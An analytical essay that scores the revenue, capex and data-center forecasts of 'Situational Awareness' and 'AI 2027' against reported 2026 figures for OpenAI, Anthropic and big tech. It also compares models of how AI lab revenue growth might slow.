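| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | Nearly $1T in today's dollars | Whole boom |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | About 40% of GDP | Ten years combined |
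| All investment in China | Over 40% of GDP | Each year for two decades |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | Over 60% of GDP | Whole war |
| British and Japanese borrowing in the Second World War | Over 100% of GDP | Whole war |

The percentages cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. Spending on British railways averaged about 4% of GDP a year, the closest match to AI's 3%, and private investors paid for it. China's 40% includes all of the country's investment, such as housing and roads. Governments paid for Apollo and the wars, and didn't need to earn the money back from customers.

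The comparisons are good evidence that a rich economy can spend $1 trillion a year on one technology, but they don't show whether the spending earns a return. They support the 2027 figure much better than the later ones. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, $8 trillion in 2030 would be about a quarter of US GDP, although some of the spending would be abroad. Of the comparisons, only China's total investment and wartime borrowing are on that scale.

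### Revenue: late, and by how much depends on whose

The table extends the essay's trend from $2 billion at the end of February 2024 and sets it beside the reported run rates.

| Date | Essay's trend | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $6B | $5B | $1B |
| End of 2025 | $25B | about $20B | about $9B |
| End of July 2026 | $57B | | $65B |
| 30 September 2026 | $72B | about $50B | about $71B |
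| 31 October 2026 | $81B | | about $81B |
| 30 November 2026 | $91B | $50B | |

OpenAI's revenue fell further and further below the trend line drawn from its own earlier revenue, and its run rate was flat in October and November. Anthropic's run rate matched that line almost exactly in the autumn, which was partly luck, since the line wasn't based on Anthropic's revenue.

The forecast was about one big technology company, which neither lab is, and by mid-2026 it had clearly not come true. Microsoft's AI business passed a run rate of $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), and Dubach notes that Google had not reached $100 billion. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, did pass $100 billion a year, but that figure covers all cloud services. Even Anthropic, the most successful AI seller of any kind, had a run rate of just over $65 billion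 at the end of July, as Reuters reported.

Reviewers agree that revenue fell short of the forecast but disagree on how much that matters. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) put the best figure at $60 billion. A commenter replied that missing by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad". On a trend that doubles every six months, falling short by a factor of two means being six months late, which is a small error for a two-year forecast but a large one for anyone signing a compute contract.

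*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), published in June, was stricter and did not count the revenue forecast as a success. Its figure of $19–20 billion for Anthropic was badly out of date, since press reports had put the run rate above $47 billion in May. With an updated figure, the forecast would still have missed, but by less.

A looser version of the claim did come true. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) quotes a later chapter in which Aschenbrenner expects AI to "drive $100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026. If that means the industry's combined run rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100B in August 2026. But the *Scorecard* grades ambiguous claims by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, and the sentence about "a big tech company" is hard to read as a combined total.

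### Investment: ahead of forecast

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Situational Awareness* forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. If at least 70% of the four companies' capex is for AI, they would meet that forecast on their own. Harris and the *Scorecard* both report that investment is running ahead of the essay's forecast.

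The forecast of over $1 trillion in 2027 also looks reachable. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

It is less clear that Situational Awareness was right about the mechanism. The companies raised their spending before any of them reported $100 billion of AI revenue, so the milestone wasn't needed to get this far. No company has made a bond sale of several hundred billion dollars. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Investors have also started to object. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's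 *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results.

The labs' fundraising fits Aschenbrenner's account better. Anthropic, whose revenue had surged, raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's investors have grown more worried about its finances.

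### Clusters: the hardest to score

The essay's cost estimates have held up well. It put the cost of a gigawatt in 2026 at "tens of billions" of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion.

The timing is less certain. Nathan Delisle audited the essay's numbers in June 2025 and found its pace of compute growth "roughly supported", according to the *Scorecard*, with individual models up to about three times above or below the trend. The largest clusters were behind at that point. The trend implied about 300,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, but the most that companies had acknowledged using for a single training run was roughly 100,000 to 150,000.

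Later reviewers have mostly not scored the cluster forecast separately from the investment forecast. The *Scorecard* has one entry for "massive capex acceleration toward trillion-dollar scale" and marks it as exceeded, so it counts the success of the investment forecast as success for the cluster forecast too. Total investment can double every year while the largest cluster falls behind, if companies spread their chips over many sites or use them to serve customers. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters.

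Dubach is also favorable, but much of his evidence consists of plans, such as Meta's 7.5-gigawatt Hyperion project in Louisiana. At $38 billion a gigawatt, Hyperion would cost about $285 billion. That would be in line with the essay's 2028 cluster if Meta finishes it in time and uses enough of it for training. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to put $278 billion into its Colossus data centers in Tennessee in 2027, after budgeting $88.1 billion for all its investment in 2026.

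## How did AI 2027 set its revenue and spending figures?

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, ten months after *Situational Awareness*. It tells a story of very fast AI progress, with dates for each stage, through a fictional lab called OpenBrain that represents whichever company is in the lead. In the scenario, its rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. Romeo Dean wrote the accompanying compute forecast, which includes projections of OpenBrain's revenue and compute spending.

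Dean projects revenue and spending separately, each with its own growth rate, instead of deriving spending from revenue. The result is plausible if revenue turns out large enough to cover the spending.

### The yearly figures

The financial section of AI 2027's compute forecast gives yearly revenue and compute costs, but leaves out salaries and other expenses. An earlier section, on how OpenBrain uses its chips, gives a second set of spending totals and the share spent on training runs. Multiplying these totals by that share gives the training costs in the last column.

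| Year | Revenue | Compute cost (financial part) | Compute cost (usage part) | Of which training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1B | $1.8B | | |
| 2024 | $4B | $6B | $5.4B | $2.2B |
| 2025 | $14B | $16B | $12.5B | $5B |
| 2026 | $45B | $40B | $30B | $12B |
| 2027 | $140B | $100B | $120B | $28B |

The difference between the two sets of compute costs matters most for the last step, 2027, when costs grow by a factor of 2.5 in one set and 4 in the other. Dean summarizes revenue and costs as both growing "around 3x/year". Between 2024 and 2027, revenue grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while costs grow by a factor of 2.6 a year in the financial part and 2.8 in the usage part.

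For revenue, Dean starts from OpenAI's $1 billion in 2023 and roughly $4 billion in 2024. Annual growth then slows from 4x to 3.5x, 3.2x and 3.1x. He expects growth to stay that high because customers will pay a lot for AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, and eventually for "drop in remote workers".

AI 2027 derives its spending figures from Dean's compute supply forecast, in which the leading lab's compute grows 3.4 times a year and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. Spending therefore has to grow by 3.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.4 times a year. Dean expects faster growth early on and slower growth once labs design their own chips.

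Dean also estimates past growth in OpenAI's compute spending. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train in 2022, and if that was 20% to 40% of the company's compute spending that year, spending grew by a factor of 11 to 22 by 2024. That is growth over two years, or about 3.3 to 4.7 times a year, though Dean calls it a yearly rate. The error doesn't affect the projection, which doesn't use this number.

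Dean says the usage and financial parts are "far more conditional" on the scenario's rapid AI progress than the parts on chip supply, though the financial part is also labelled "uncertain but informed", which sounds more confident. The dependence is clearest in 2027, when OpenBrain delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. The share of its compute that serves outside customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% by the end of 2027, yet its revenue triples. On Dean's numbers, OpenBrain earns about $40,000 a year from each H100-equivalent that serves customers in 2026 and nearly $80,000 in 2027. Either customers pay much more for the same computing power, or the models become efficient enough to do twice as much paid work with it.

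### The $50 billion run rate and the $90 billion of data centers

Dean expects OpenBrain to start building its own data centers in late 2026, which he considers consistent with a run rate of $50 billion by the end of that year. Over the rest of the period, OpenBrain spends about $90 billion, enough for 6 million H100-equivalents at $15,000 each, and ends up owning about 6% of the world's AI compute. The $15,000 is Dean's 2027 price for chips with their servers and networking. It excludes buildings and power supply, so the full cost would be higher.

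OpenBrain's revenue exceeds its compute costs by $5 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, before salaries. If the $90 billion comes on top of the yearly compute costs, OpenBrain has to raise at least half of it from investors or lenders.

The $50 billion run rate also doesn't fit the $45 billion of revenue in the yearly table for 2026. When revenue triples smoothly over a year, the year's total is only about 60% of the run rate at the end of it. Revenue of $45 billion in 2026 would therefore mean a run rate of about $75 billion in December, and a $50 billion run rate would mean revenue of about $30 billion. This puts the yearly table three or four months ahead of the run-rate figures, so a lab can exceed the run-rate figure and still fall short of the yearly one.

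### FutureSearch's route to $100 billion

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, worked out what a lab would have to sell to reach a $100 billion revenue run rate by mid-2027. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* uses OpenAI as the example.

| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT subscriptions | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8× |
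| Business software that assists workers | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6× |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125× |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3× |

FutureSearch gives a total of $99 billion, although the rows add up to $94.5 billion. Two-thirds comes from agents, which barely existed as a business in early 2025. FutureSearch divides agents into personal assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers (such as analysts), software engineers, and researchers.

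AI 2027 argues that an agent replacing a full-time worker can cost a significant fraction of a salary and still save the customer money. Revenue of $62.6 billion a year would take about 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month, or 26 million at $200 a month. The consumer row would take about 60 million subscribers at $20 a month. These prices are only examples, and a different mix could produce the same revenue.

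FutureSearch also compared OpenAI with earlier companies. The record time for growing from nothing to a $100 billion run rate has been falling by about 40% a decade. Dean cites the same work to say that going from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever but on trend. This trend was a poor guide to Anthropic's later growth, from a run rate of $1 billion to about $81 billion in 22 months.

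If revenue were still tripling each year, a run rate of $100 billion in mid-2027 would mean about $105 billion in revenue for the whole year. That agrees with the $50 billion run rate at the end of 2026 and is well below Dean's $140 billion. FutureSearch's breakdown therefore supports the slower of the forecast's two revenue paths.

One commenter on the scenario pointed out that FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, when the real number was 20 million. He also thought the revenue breakdown assumed OpenBrain would have a near-monopoly on agents, though it leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months and large business software contracts often take longer than that to close. An author replied that the exact breakdown mattered less than whether plausible prices and customer numbers could reach the $100 billion range. He added that AI 2027 describes a plausible path on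 the fast side of what the team expected, and that $140 billion might be low for a world with agents that good. If so, the revenue forecast depends on the capability forecast and is at least as uncertain, so it shouldn't be used as a median estimate on its own.

FutureSearch was partly right about which products would bring in revenue. Its list included coding agents, which probably drove the surge in 2026. But it rejected sales of direct access to models, which customers mostly pay for by usage, as a major source of growth, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees. How wrong this makes the breakdown depends on whether a coding agent billed by usage is classed as an agent or as direct access. The breakdown also omits advertising, and ChatGPT's advertising business has already reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

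### Two data points, and the next cluster

Another commenter questioned the claim that AI companies triple their revenue each year, because it seemed to rest on two data points, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024, and a straight line fits any two points. An author conceded that describing this as the trend of "the last few years" might be an overstatement, since there were only two years of data. But he said that Epoch AI had several figures for each year, that there were also revenue projections, and that FutureSearch had shown a plausible way to reach $100 billion.

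The extra figures come from the same two years, so they have the weakness of any short series. FutureSearch's breakdown is a different kind of evidence, which depends on AI agents working. OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion was 3.5 times its 2024 revenue, the same factor as in Dean's table. Growth in 2026 looks slower. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, or 2.7 times the 2025 figure.

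A third commenter asked who would pay for the next training cluster. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when the scenario came out, had disappointed people, and he doubted that investors would then put $100 billion into something far bigger.

Another reader tried to show where the money might come from. OpenAI had already raised about $30 billion for a data center in Abilene, Texas, while expecting $12 billion of revenue in 2025. If revenue tripled every year, it would grow about fivefold, to $60 billion, in the year and a half before the next generation of chips. If fundraising grew at the same rate, it would reach $150 billion. But he called actually raising that much "a separate matter", and he thought a single customer would struggle to get the chips that money would buy in early 2027. The training run itself would last three or four months and cost only about $15 billion.

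The skeptic replied that expecting investment to rise in proportion to revenue was "a huge leap of faith", because investors wouldn't provide the money if the next model fell short of expectations.

OpenAI's experience in late 2026 was a partial test of this argument. Its GPT-6.2 model had what Hindustan Times calls a lackluster debut, sales stalled, and the company shrank its funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had sought. The disappointing model made capital more expensive, but OpenAI still raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. A lab with less cash, or one with two weak models in a row, might do worse.

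### The forecast beside late 2026

| Figure | AI 2027 | Reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $14B | $13.07B (OpenAI) |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $18B | about $20B (OpenAI) |
| Revenue, 2026 | $45B | $33.24B in nine months (Anthropic); about $35B for the year (OpenAI) |
| Run rate, end of 2026 | $50B–$55B | about $81B on 31 October (Anthropic); $50B on 30 November (OpenAI) |
| Compute cost, 2026 | $40B | $8.95B in the first half (Anthropic) |
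| Revenue, 2027 | $140B | $105B expected (OpenAI) |

The $55 billion figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where the AI Futures Project restated its AI 2027 prediction for the end of 2026.

Anthropic passed a run rate of $50 billion around June 2026, about six months earlier than in the scenario. OpenAI reached about $50 billion in September and was still there at the end of November. Reuters had separately reported the September figure, according to the Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Only Mills' report of nearly $70 billion put OpenAI clearly above $50 billion, and that figure was probably a year-end target. Overall, Anthropic was far above the scenario's run rate and OpenAI was level with it.

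Anthropic's lead over the scenario is smaller when measured against the yearly table. If its sales in the last quarter only matched its October run rate, Anthropic would book about $54 billion in 2026, 20% more than the scenario's $45 billion. OpenAI would be about 20% below the scenario. Comparing Anthropic with the scenario is fair because OpenBrain represents the leading lab, but it is generous to the forecast because nobody had to predict which lab would lead.

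Anthropic probably spent less on compute in 2026 than AI 2027 forecast. To match the scenario's $40 billion, it would have had to spend about $31 billion in the second half of the year, three and a half times what it spent in the first. OpenAI is probably closer to the forecast or above it. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 on top of roughly $35 billion of revenue, for total spending of about $80 billion, and compute is its largest cost. In the scenario, one company has both the highest revenue and the largest compute bill, but in 2026 these were probably two different companies.

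Nobody can check AI 2027's $90 billion figure for data centers against actual spending yet, because most of that spending is forecast for 2027 and the labs still rent most of their capacity.

### Revenue ahead, scenario behind

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project calculated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run, since the project doubted that anyone had done one substantially bigger than GPT-4.5's. Later in 2026 it raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from dropping older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been running late.

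The overall pace can be below 100% even when revenue is growing fast, because it averages predictions about very different things. In the early 2026 grading, OpenAI's valuation was moving at 44% of the predicted speed. The speed-up that AI gives to AI companies' own software research was moving at only 17%, largely because the starting estimate was later judged to have been too high. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, so averaging by category was judged better.

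About 14 months after AI 2027 was published, Anthropic reached a revenue run rate that the scenario had predicted for month 20, which is 1.4 times the predicted speed. Measured against the scenario's yearly table, which implies about $75 billion in December, Anthropic was only about two months early, or 1.1 times the predicted speed. At 75% of the scenario's speed, it would have reached that run rate in mid-2027.

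Customers in 2026 paid more than AI 2027 had predicted, for AI that was less capable than that of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional lab. Revenue depends on how useful a model is to businesses today, while the scenario's later events depend on AI that can do AI research. A coding agent can sell extremely well without speeding up its maker's research very much. The AI 2027 team still treats revenue as serious evidence about capability, and has since added it as one of three ways to set its timeline model.

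The revenue forecast was easier to make through the end of 2026, because a steady tripling of OpenAI's known sales accounts for most of it without any superhuman AI. In 2027 the scenario has agents doing the work of employees, and Dean's $140 billion is meant to reflect that. Anthropic could reach $140 billion with a much less dramatic change, since its run rate would only have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year from October's level. OpenAI's run rate would have to more than triple during 2027 for it to earn even the $105 billion it expects. In autumn 2026 FutureSearch projected a run rate of about $95 billion for OpenAI in June 2027, close to the figure in its original breakdown, but it started from $63–68 billion at the end of 2026. Starting from $50 billion, the same quarterly growth of 20–25% gives about $72–78 billion.

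## Will revenue keep multiplying at a constant rate or slow down?

Any revenue forecast that extends more than a year ahead needs an assumption about the growth rate. The two basic choices are to hold it constant (a constant exponential) or let it decline (decaying growth). *Situational Awareness* held it constant, with revenue doubling every six months until it reached $100 billion, while AI 2027 lowered the yearly growth factor from 4 to 3.1.

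A constant exponential multiplies revenue by the same factor g every year. After n years,

> revenue = starting revenue × g^n

In decaying growth, the yearly factor shrinks towards 1. A simple way to model this is to take the logarithm of each year's factor and assume that it is always a fixed fraction d of the previous year's. If revenue triples in the first year and d is 0.6, the logarithm shrinks by 40% a year, and the yearly factors are 3, 1.93, 1.49, 1.27 and so on. After n years,

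> revenue = starting revenue × g^(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1))

The exponent can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − d), so revenue has a ceiling:

> ceiling = starting revenue × g^(1 ÷ (1 − d))

The table starts both curves from the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning between them in August 2026, with g = 3.

| August | Constant | Decaying (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105B | $105B |
| 2027 | $315B | $315B |
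| 2028 | $945B | $610B |
| 2029 | $2.8T | $900B |
| 2030 | $8.5T | $1.15T |
| Ceiling | none | $1.6T |

The curves are identical for the first year, so a forecaster can't use August 2027 revenue to determine which one is right. They differ by a factor of three by 2029 and a factor of seven by 2030.

The decaying curve also depends heavily on d, though mostly in the long run.

| d | August 2029 | Ceiling |
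|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $720B | $945B |
| 0.6 | $900B | $1.6T |
| 0.7 | $1.2T | $4.1T |
| 0.8 | $1.5T | $25.5T |

Raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 roughly doubles revenue in 2029 but multiplies the ceiling by 27. The ceiling is therefore closer to an assumption than a finding. Growth in the formula also falls toward zero, whereas mature technology giants have recently grown by 20–30% a year, according to You and Bye. With d = 0.6, growth drops below that range in the fifth year, so the formula is best used for three or four years.

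Published forecasts for the labs mostly look like decaying curves with d around 0.7. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's listing, gave a prospective investor forecasts of $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027, $442 billion for 2029 and over $600 billion for 2030, according to a social media post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026). The yearly growth factor falls from 2.6 in 2027 to about 1.4 in 2030, which implies d of about 0.7 and a ceiling near $1.5 trillion for Anthropic alone. Goldman has a reason to be optimistic because it is selling the shares, but the brokerage New Street Research has a similar forecast of $53 billion in 2026 and $505 billion in 2030, as reported in CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*.

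OpenAI now projects that its revenue growth will speed up, whereas it previously expected a slowdown. In autumn 2025 it projected growth of 2.3 times in 2026, 2 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028, a decaying curve with d of about 0.75. It now expects about 2.7 times in 2026 and 3 times in 2027.

### The case for a slowdown

Few companies of this size have grown this fast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (October 2025) found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue within a decade, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth was 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the two labs' combined $105 billion would reach only about $230 billion in August 2029.

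The search also found companies that more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice, starting from about $28 billion. The drug maker Gilead did it in 2014 with a new hepatitis C treatment, and the gas exporter Cheniere did it in 2022 during a price spike. Both companies' revenue flattened and then fell over the next two years. Outside the US, TikTok's owner ByteDance went from $10 billion to $100 billion in five years. The list may be incomplete, because the search relied largely on asking AI models for examples and spot-checking the answers.

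Anthropic has since broken the pattern. Its revenue was under $5 billion in 2025 and is on track for about $54 billion in 2026. The German article *Anthropic Aktie* reports that 13 analysts expect between $105 billion and $153.9 billion in 2027, with a consensus of $126.9 billion. Even if the lowest estimate is right, Anthropic will have grown in about two years as much as Tesla and Meta did in seven. The precedents were therefore a poor guide to whether a lab could get near $100 billion quickly, though they may still be a fair guide to OpenAI, whose run rate didn't grow in October and November.

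A second argument for a slowdown is that the market will fill up. Epoch AI made a very rough estimate of what OpenAI could earn from its existing and near-term products. It assumed that:

- tasks people can do remotely account for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy,
- AI makes those tasks 10% more productive, and
- OpenAI captures 10% of the gain.

That gives about $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $131 billion by the end of October 2026, and both curves pass $220 billion before August 2027. Either the labs are close to saturating this market or the assumptions are too low. The estimate covered only what OpenAI could capture within about three years, and Epoch AI expected the eventual market to be much larger. Anthropic reportedly believes it is pursuing a $30 trillion market, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to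 nearly $17B last quarter* (2026). That is more than 100 times the $220 billion estimate, so the two figures are of little help in predicting when growth will slow.

More direct evidence of saturation comes from Anthropic's biggest customers. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, have been pushing staff to use in-house tools. Companies of all kinds have started to monitor their AI spending and limit how much AI their engineers can use. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate".

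The supply of chips could also slow revenue growth, because a lab can't sell more than its chips can serve. Epoch AI argues that the top labs have been able to grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute because they started with a small share of it, and that this will get harder as their share rises.

Finally, long extrapolations of current growth quickly become absurd. If Anthropic's run rate grew tenfold every year from the $9 billion it reached at the end of 2025, it would be $90 trillion at the end of 2029, most of the world economy. Trends measured over shorter periods can give even more absurd results. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported in June 2026 that the run rate was $47 billion and doubling roughly every six weeks. At that pace it would pass the world economy in about 15 months, but it did not double in the next five months.

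You and Bye calculate that if revenue keeps tripling, the two labs would earn as much as the whole world economy produces today in about six years. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a reasonable forecast. Growth must therefore slow eventually, but that is little help in forecasting the next three years. At a constant growth rate, revenue would reach $2.8 trillion in 2029, which is under 3% of the world economy and would be extraordinary but not impossible.

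### How the labs' own forecasts have done

The growth rate of the two labs' combined revenue rose in 2025 and again in early 2026, whereas a decaying curve would have had it fall. The labs had mostly forecast slower growth than they got. In mid-2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had projected $2 billion of revenue for that year in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, and that OpenAI's goal was $13 billion.

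| Lab | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 revenue of $2B, or $4B if things went well | $4.59B |
| Anthropic | 2026 revenue of at most 4× 2025, or $18.4B | $33.24B in nine months |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026: $10.9B | $11.56B |
| Anthropic | Run rate over $50B by the end of July 2026 | $65B |
| OpenAI | 2025 revenue of $13B | $13.07B |
| OpenAI | 2026 revenue of 2.3× 2025, or about $30B | about $35B expected |
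| OpenAI | Run rate of at least $70B by the end of 2026 | $50B on 30 November |
| Both | 2027 revenue of $85B combined (optimistic) | about $89B expected in 2026 |

Anthropic has beaten every forecast in the table. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that it raised its forecast for 2026, but adding 20% to $18.4 billion gives only $22 billion. The errors are much smaller at short range. Its base case for 2025 was too low by a factor of 2.3, while its forecast for the second quarter of 2026, which the press reported with the quarter well under way, was 6% too low. Compute contracts depend on the long-range forecasts, where Anthropic's errors have been largest.

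OpenAI hit its 2025 revenue goal almost exactly and should beat the 2026 projection it made the previous autumn, but it has missed targets set during 2026. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a post on a site openly skeptical of the company, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in April of missed user and revenue targets. November's run rate was also nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which Freedom Bunker calculates was around $62 billion. Reaching the year-end target of $70 billion would take 40% growth in a single month.

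The labs' yearly forecasts have been cautious but OpenAI's more recent targets have not, possibly because the two have different uses. A company raising money has some reason to show investors a number it expects to beat, whereas a company managing its sales teams may set targets that stretch them. Neither lab has explained how it chooses its forecasts, so this is a guess. Anthropic keeps beating its forecasts, but forecasters who adjusted both labs' numbers upwards for that reason would have been wrong about OpenAI's fourth quarter.

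Anthropic could reach a run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Khaleej Times. Getting there from $81 billion at the end of October would take growth of 11% a month, slightly slower than October's 14%.

### Stacked S-curves

New products often follow an S-curve, in which sales start slowly, rise quickly as the product spreads and level off once most of the likely customers have it. If a bigger product arrives before the last one levels off, total revenue can keep growing at a roughly constant rate even though each product's sales growth slows.

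You and Bye interpret the labs' revenue history as bursts of growth that come when AI crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its revenue to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold increase, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. The next burst came with coding agents, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. If that burst fades like the previous one, growth could slow quickly. How far it slows depends on whether another threshold is close, such as agents that can take on large projects or automate office work outside programming.

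A made-up industry shows how the slowdown would look. Suppose a new product arrives every year, with a market three times as large as the last one's. Each product earns 10% of its eventual yearly revenue in its first year, 50% in its second, 90% in its third and 100% every year after that. Total revenue then triples every year. Now suppose new products stop arriving in the year when revenue is $105 billion.

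| Years after the last new product | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $105B | 3× |
| 1 | $240B | 2.3× |
| 2 | $348B | 1.45× |
| 3 | $373B | 1.07× |

Revenue still more than doubles in the first year without a new product, and growth doesn't clearly slow until two years after new products stop. A lab that had ordered compute expecting revenue to triple again would learn of the slowdown well after signing the contracts.

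It is just as easy to underestimate revenue by assuming that growth will keep slowing. Fitting a decaying curve to Anthropic's slowing quarterly growth in 2025 gives a revenue ceiling of about $23 billion a year. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $46 billion a year because a new S-curve had started, which the formula does not allow for.

It therefore matters whether revenue grows because better models do more work (progress) or because more people adopt existing models (diffusion). You and Bye expect diffusion to slow a lot after a few years, while growth from progress can last as long as progress does. Optimists and pessimists about revenue disagree largely about whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve or whether demand for AI saturates even as models improve.

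The figures in Anthropic's filing fit both explanations. The number of customers who paid at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Financial Express. Existing customers' spending was about nine times what it had been a year earlier, while total revenue over 12 months was about 13 times as high. If both figures cover the same customers, about two-thirds of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had. They may be paying more because the models can do more, or because AI use is spreading from a few teams to the whole company.

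OpenAI's sales surged in the autumn after GPT-6 and stalled after GPT-6.2, which is better evidence that capability matters, at least for a single lab. Freedom Bunker describes a *Wall Street Journal* chart, based on data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, that shows OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rising from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then falling to the mid-30s. Customers seem to switch quickly to whichever model is better, which makes one lab's revenue much harder to forecast than the total. The combined run rate rose from about $121 billion to about $131 billion in October, with all of the increase coming from Anthropic. Tripling each year from $105 billion in mid-August would have produced almost exactly that total.

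You and Bye also consider a scenario in which capabilities freeze in August 2027, after the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year. They still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry through diffusion alone. The decaying curve with d = 0.6 has about the same shape, passing $300 billion in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2030.

### Revenue as a function of capability

The AI Futures Project proposed an alternative in August 2026 that drops the calendar and ties revenue to how capable the models are. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

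> revenue = today's revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The project puts the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold a year. If a shortage of data centers halved the pace to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow only 3.2-fold a year. If AI sped up AI research, the score and revenue would both rise faster. A revenue curve that depends only on time can't account for either change.

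The project built this to forecast when AI will be able to replace a leading lab's human programmers, not to forecast compute budgets. It extrapolates revenue to the level its forecasters guess would coincide with that milestone, and combines the resulting date with those from two other methods, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results when choosing their inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

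They don't fully trust the tenfold figure. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expect it to slow soon, and their median estimate of its current growth is 5 to 7 times a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, that rate means revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. The slower rate also better fits the record of whichever lab is in the lead, which is what their model tracks. The leader's run rate grew fivefold in a year, from $13 billion at OpenAI in August 2025 to $65 billion at Anthropic in August 2026.

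Even growth of 5 to 7 times a year looks high after the autumn. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4 times a year, although the pace in October alone was close to 5 times a year. Growth of 5 to 7 times from July would bring the run rate to between $325 billion and $455 billion in July 2027, but the highest analyst estimate of revenue for all of 2027 is $153.9 billion.

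The project lists some of the method's limitations. Revenue also depends on the share of its compute that a lab uses to serve customers and on its profit margin from doing so, and both can change even if the models don't. Revenue also might not be an exponential function of the index. The forecasters accounted for these problems only by adjusting their inputs intuitively.

The formula also leaves out diffusion. It implies that a lab's revenue stops growing as soon as its models stop improving, while You and Bye expect years of further growth as customers catch up. Nor does it include competition, without which OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is hard to explain. Compute itself helps raise the index, so anyone using the formula to forecast compute has to solve for compute, capability and revenue together, and an error in any one affects the others.

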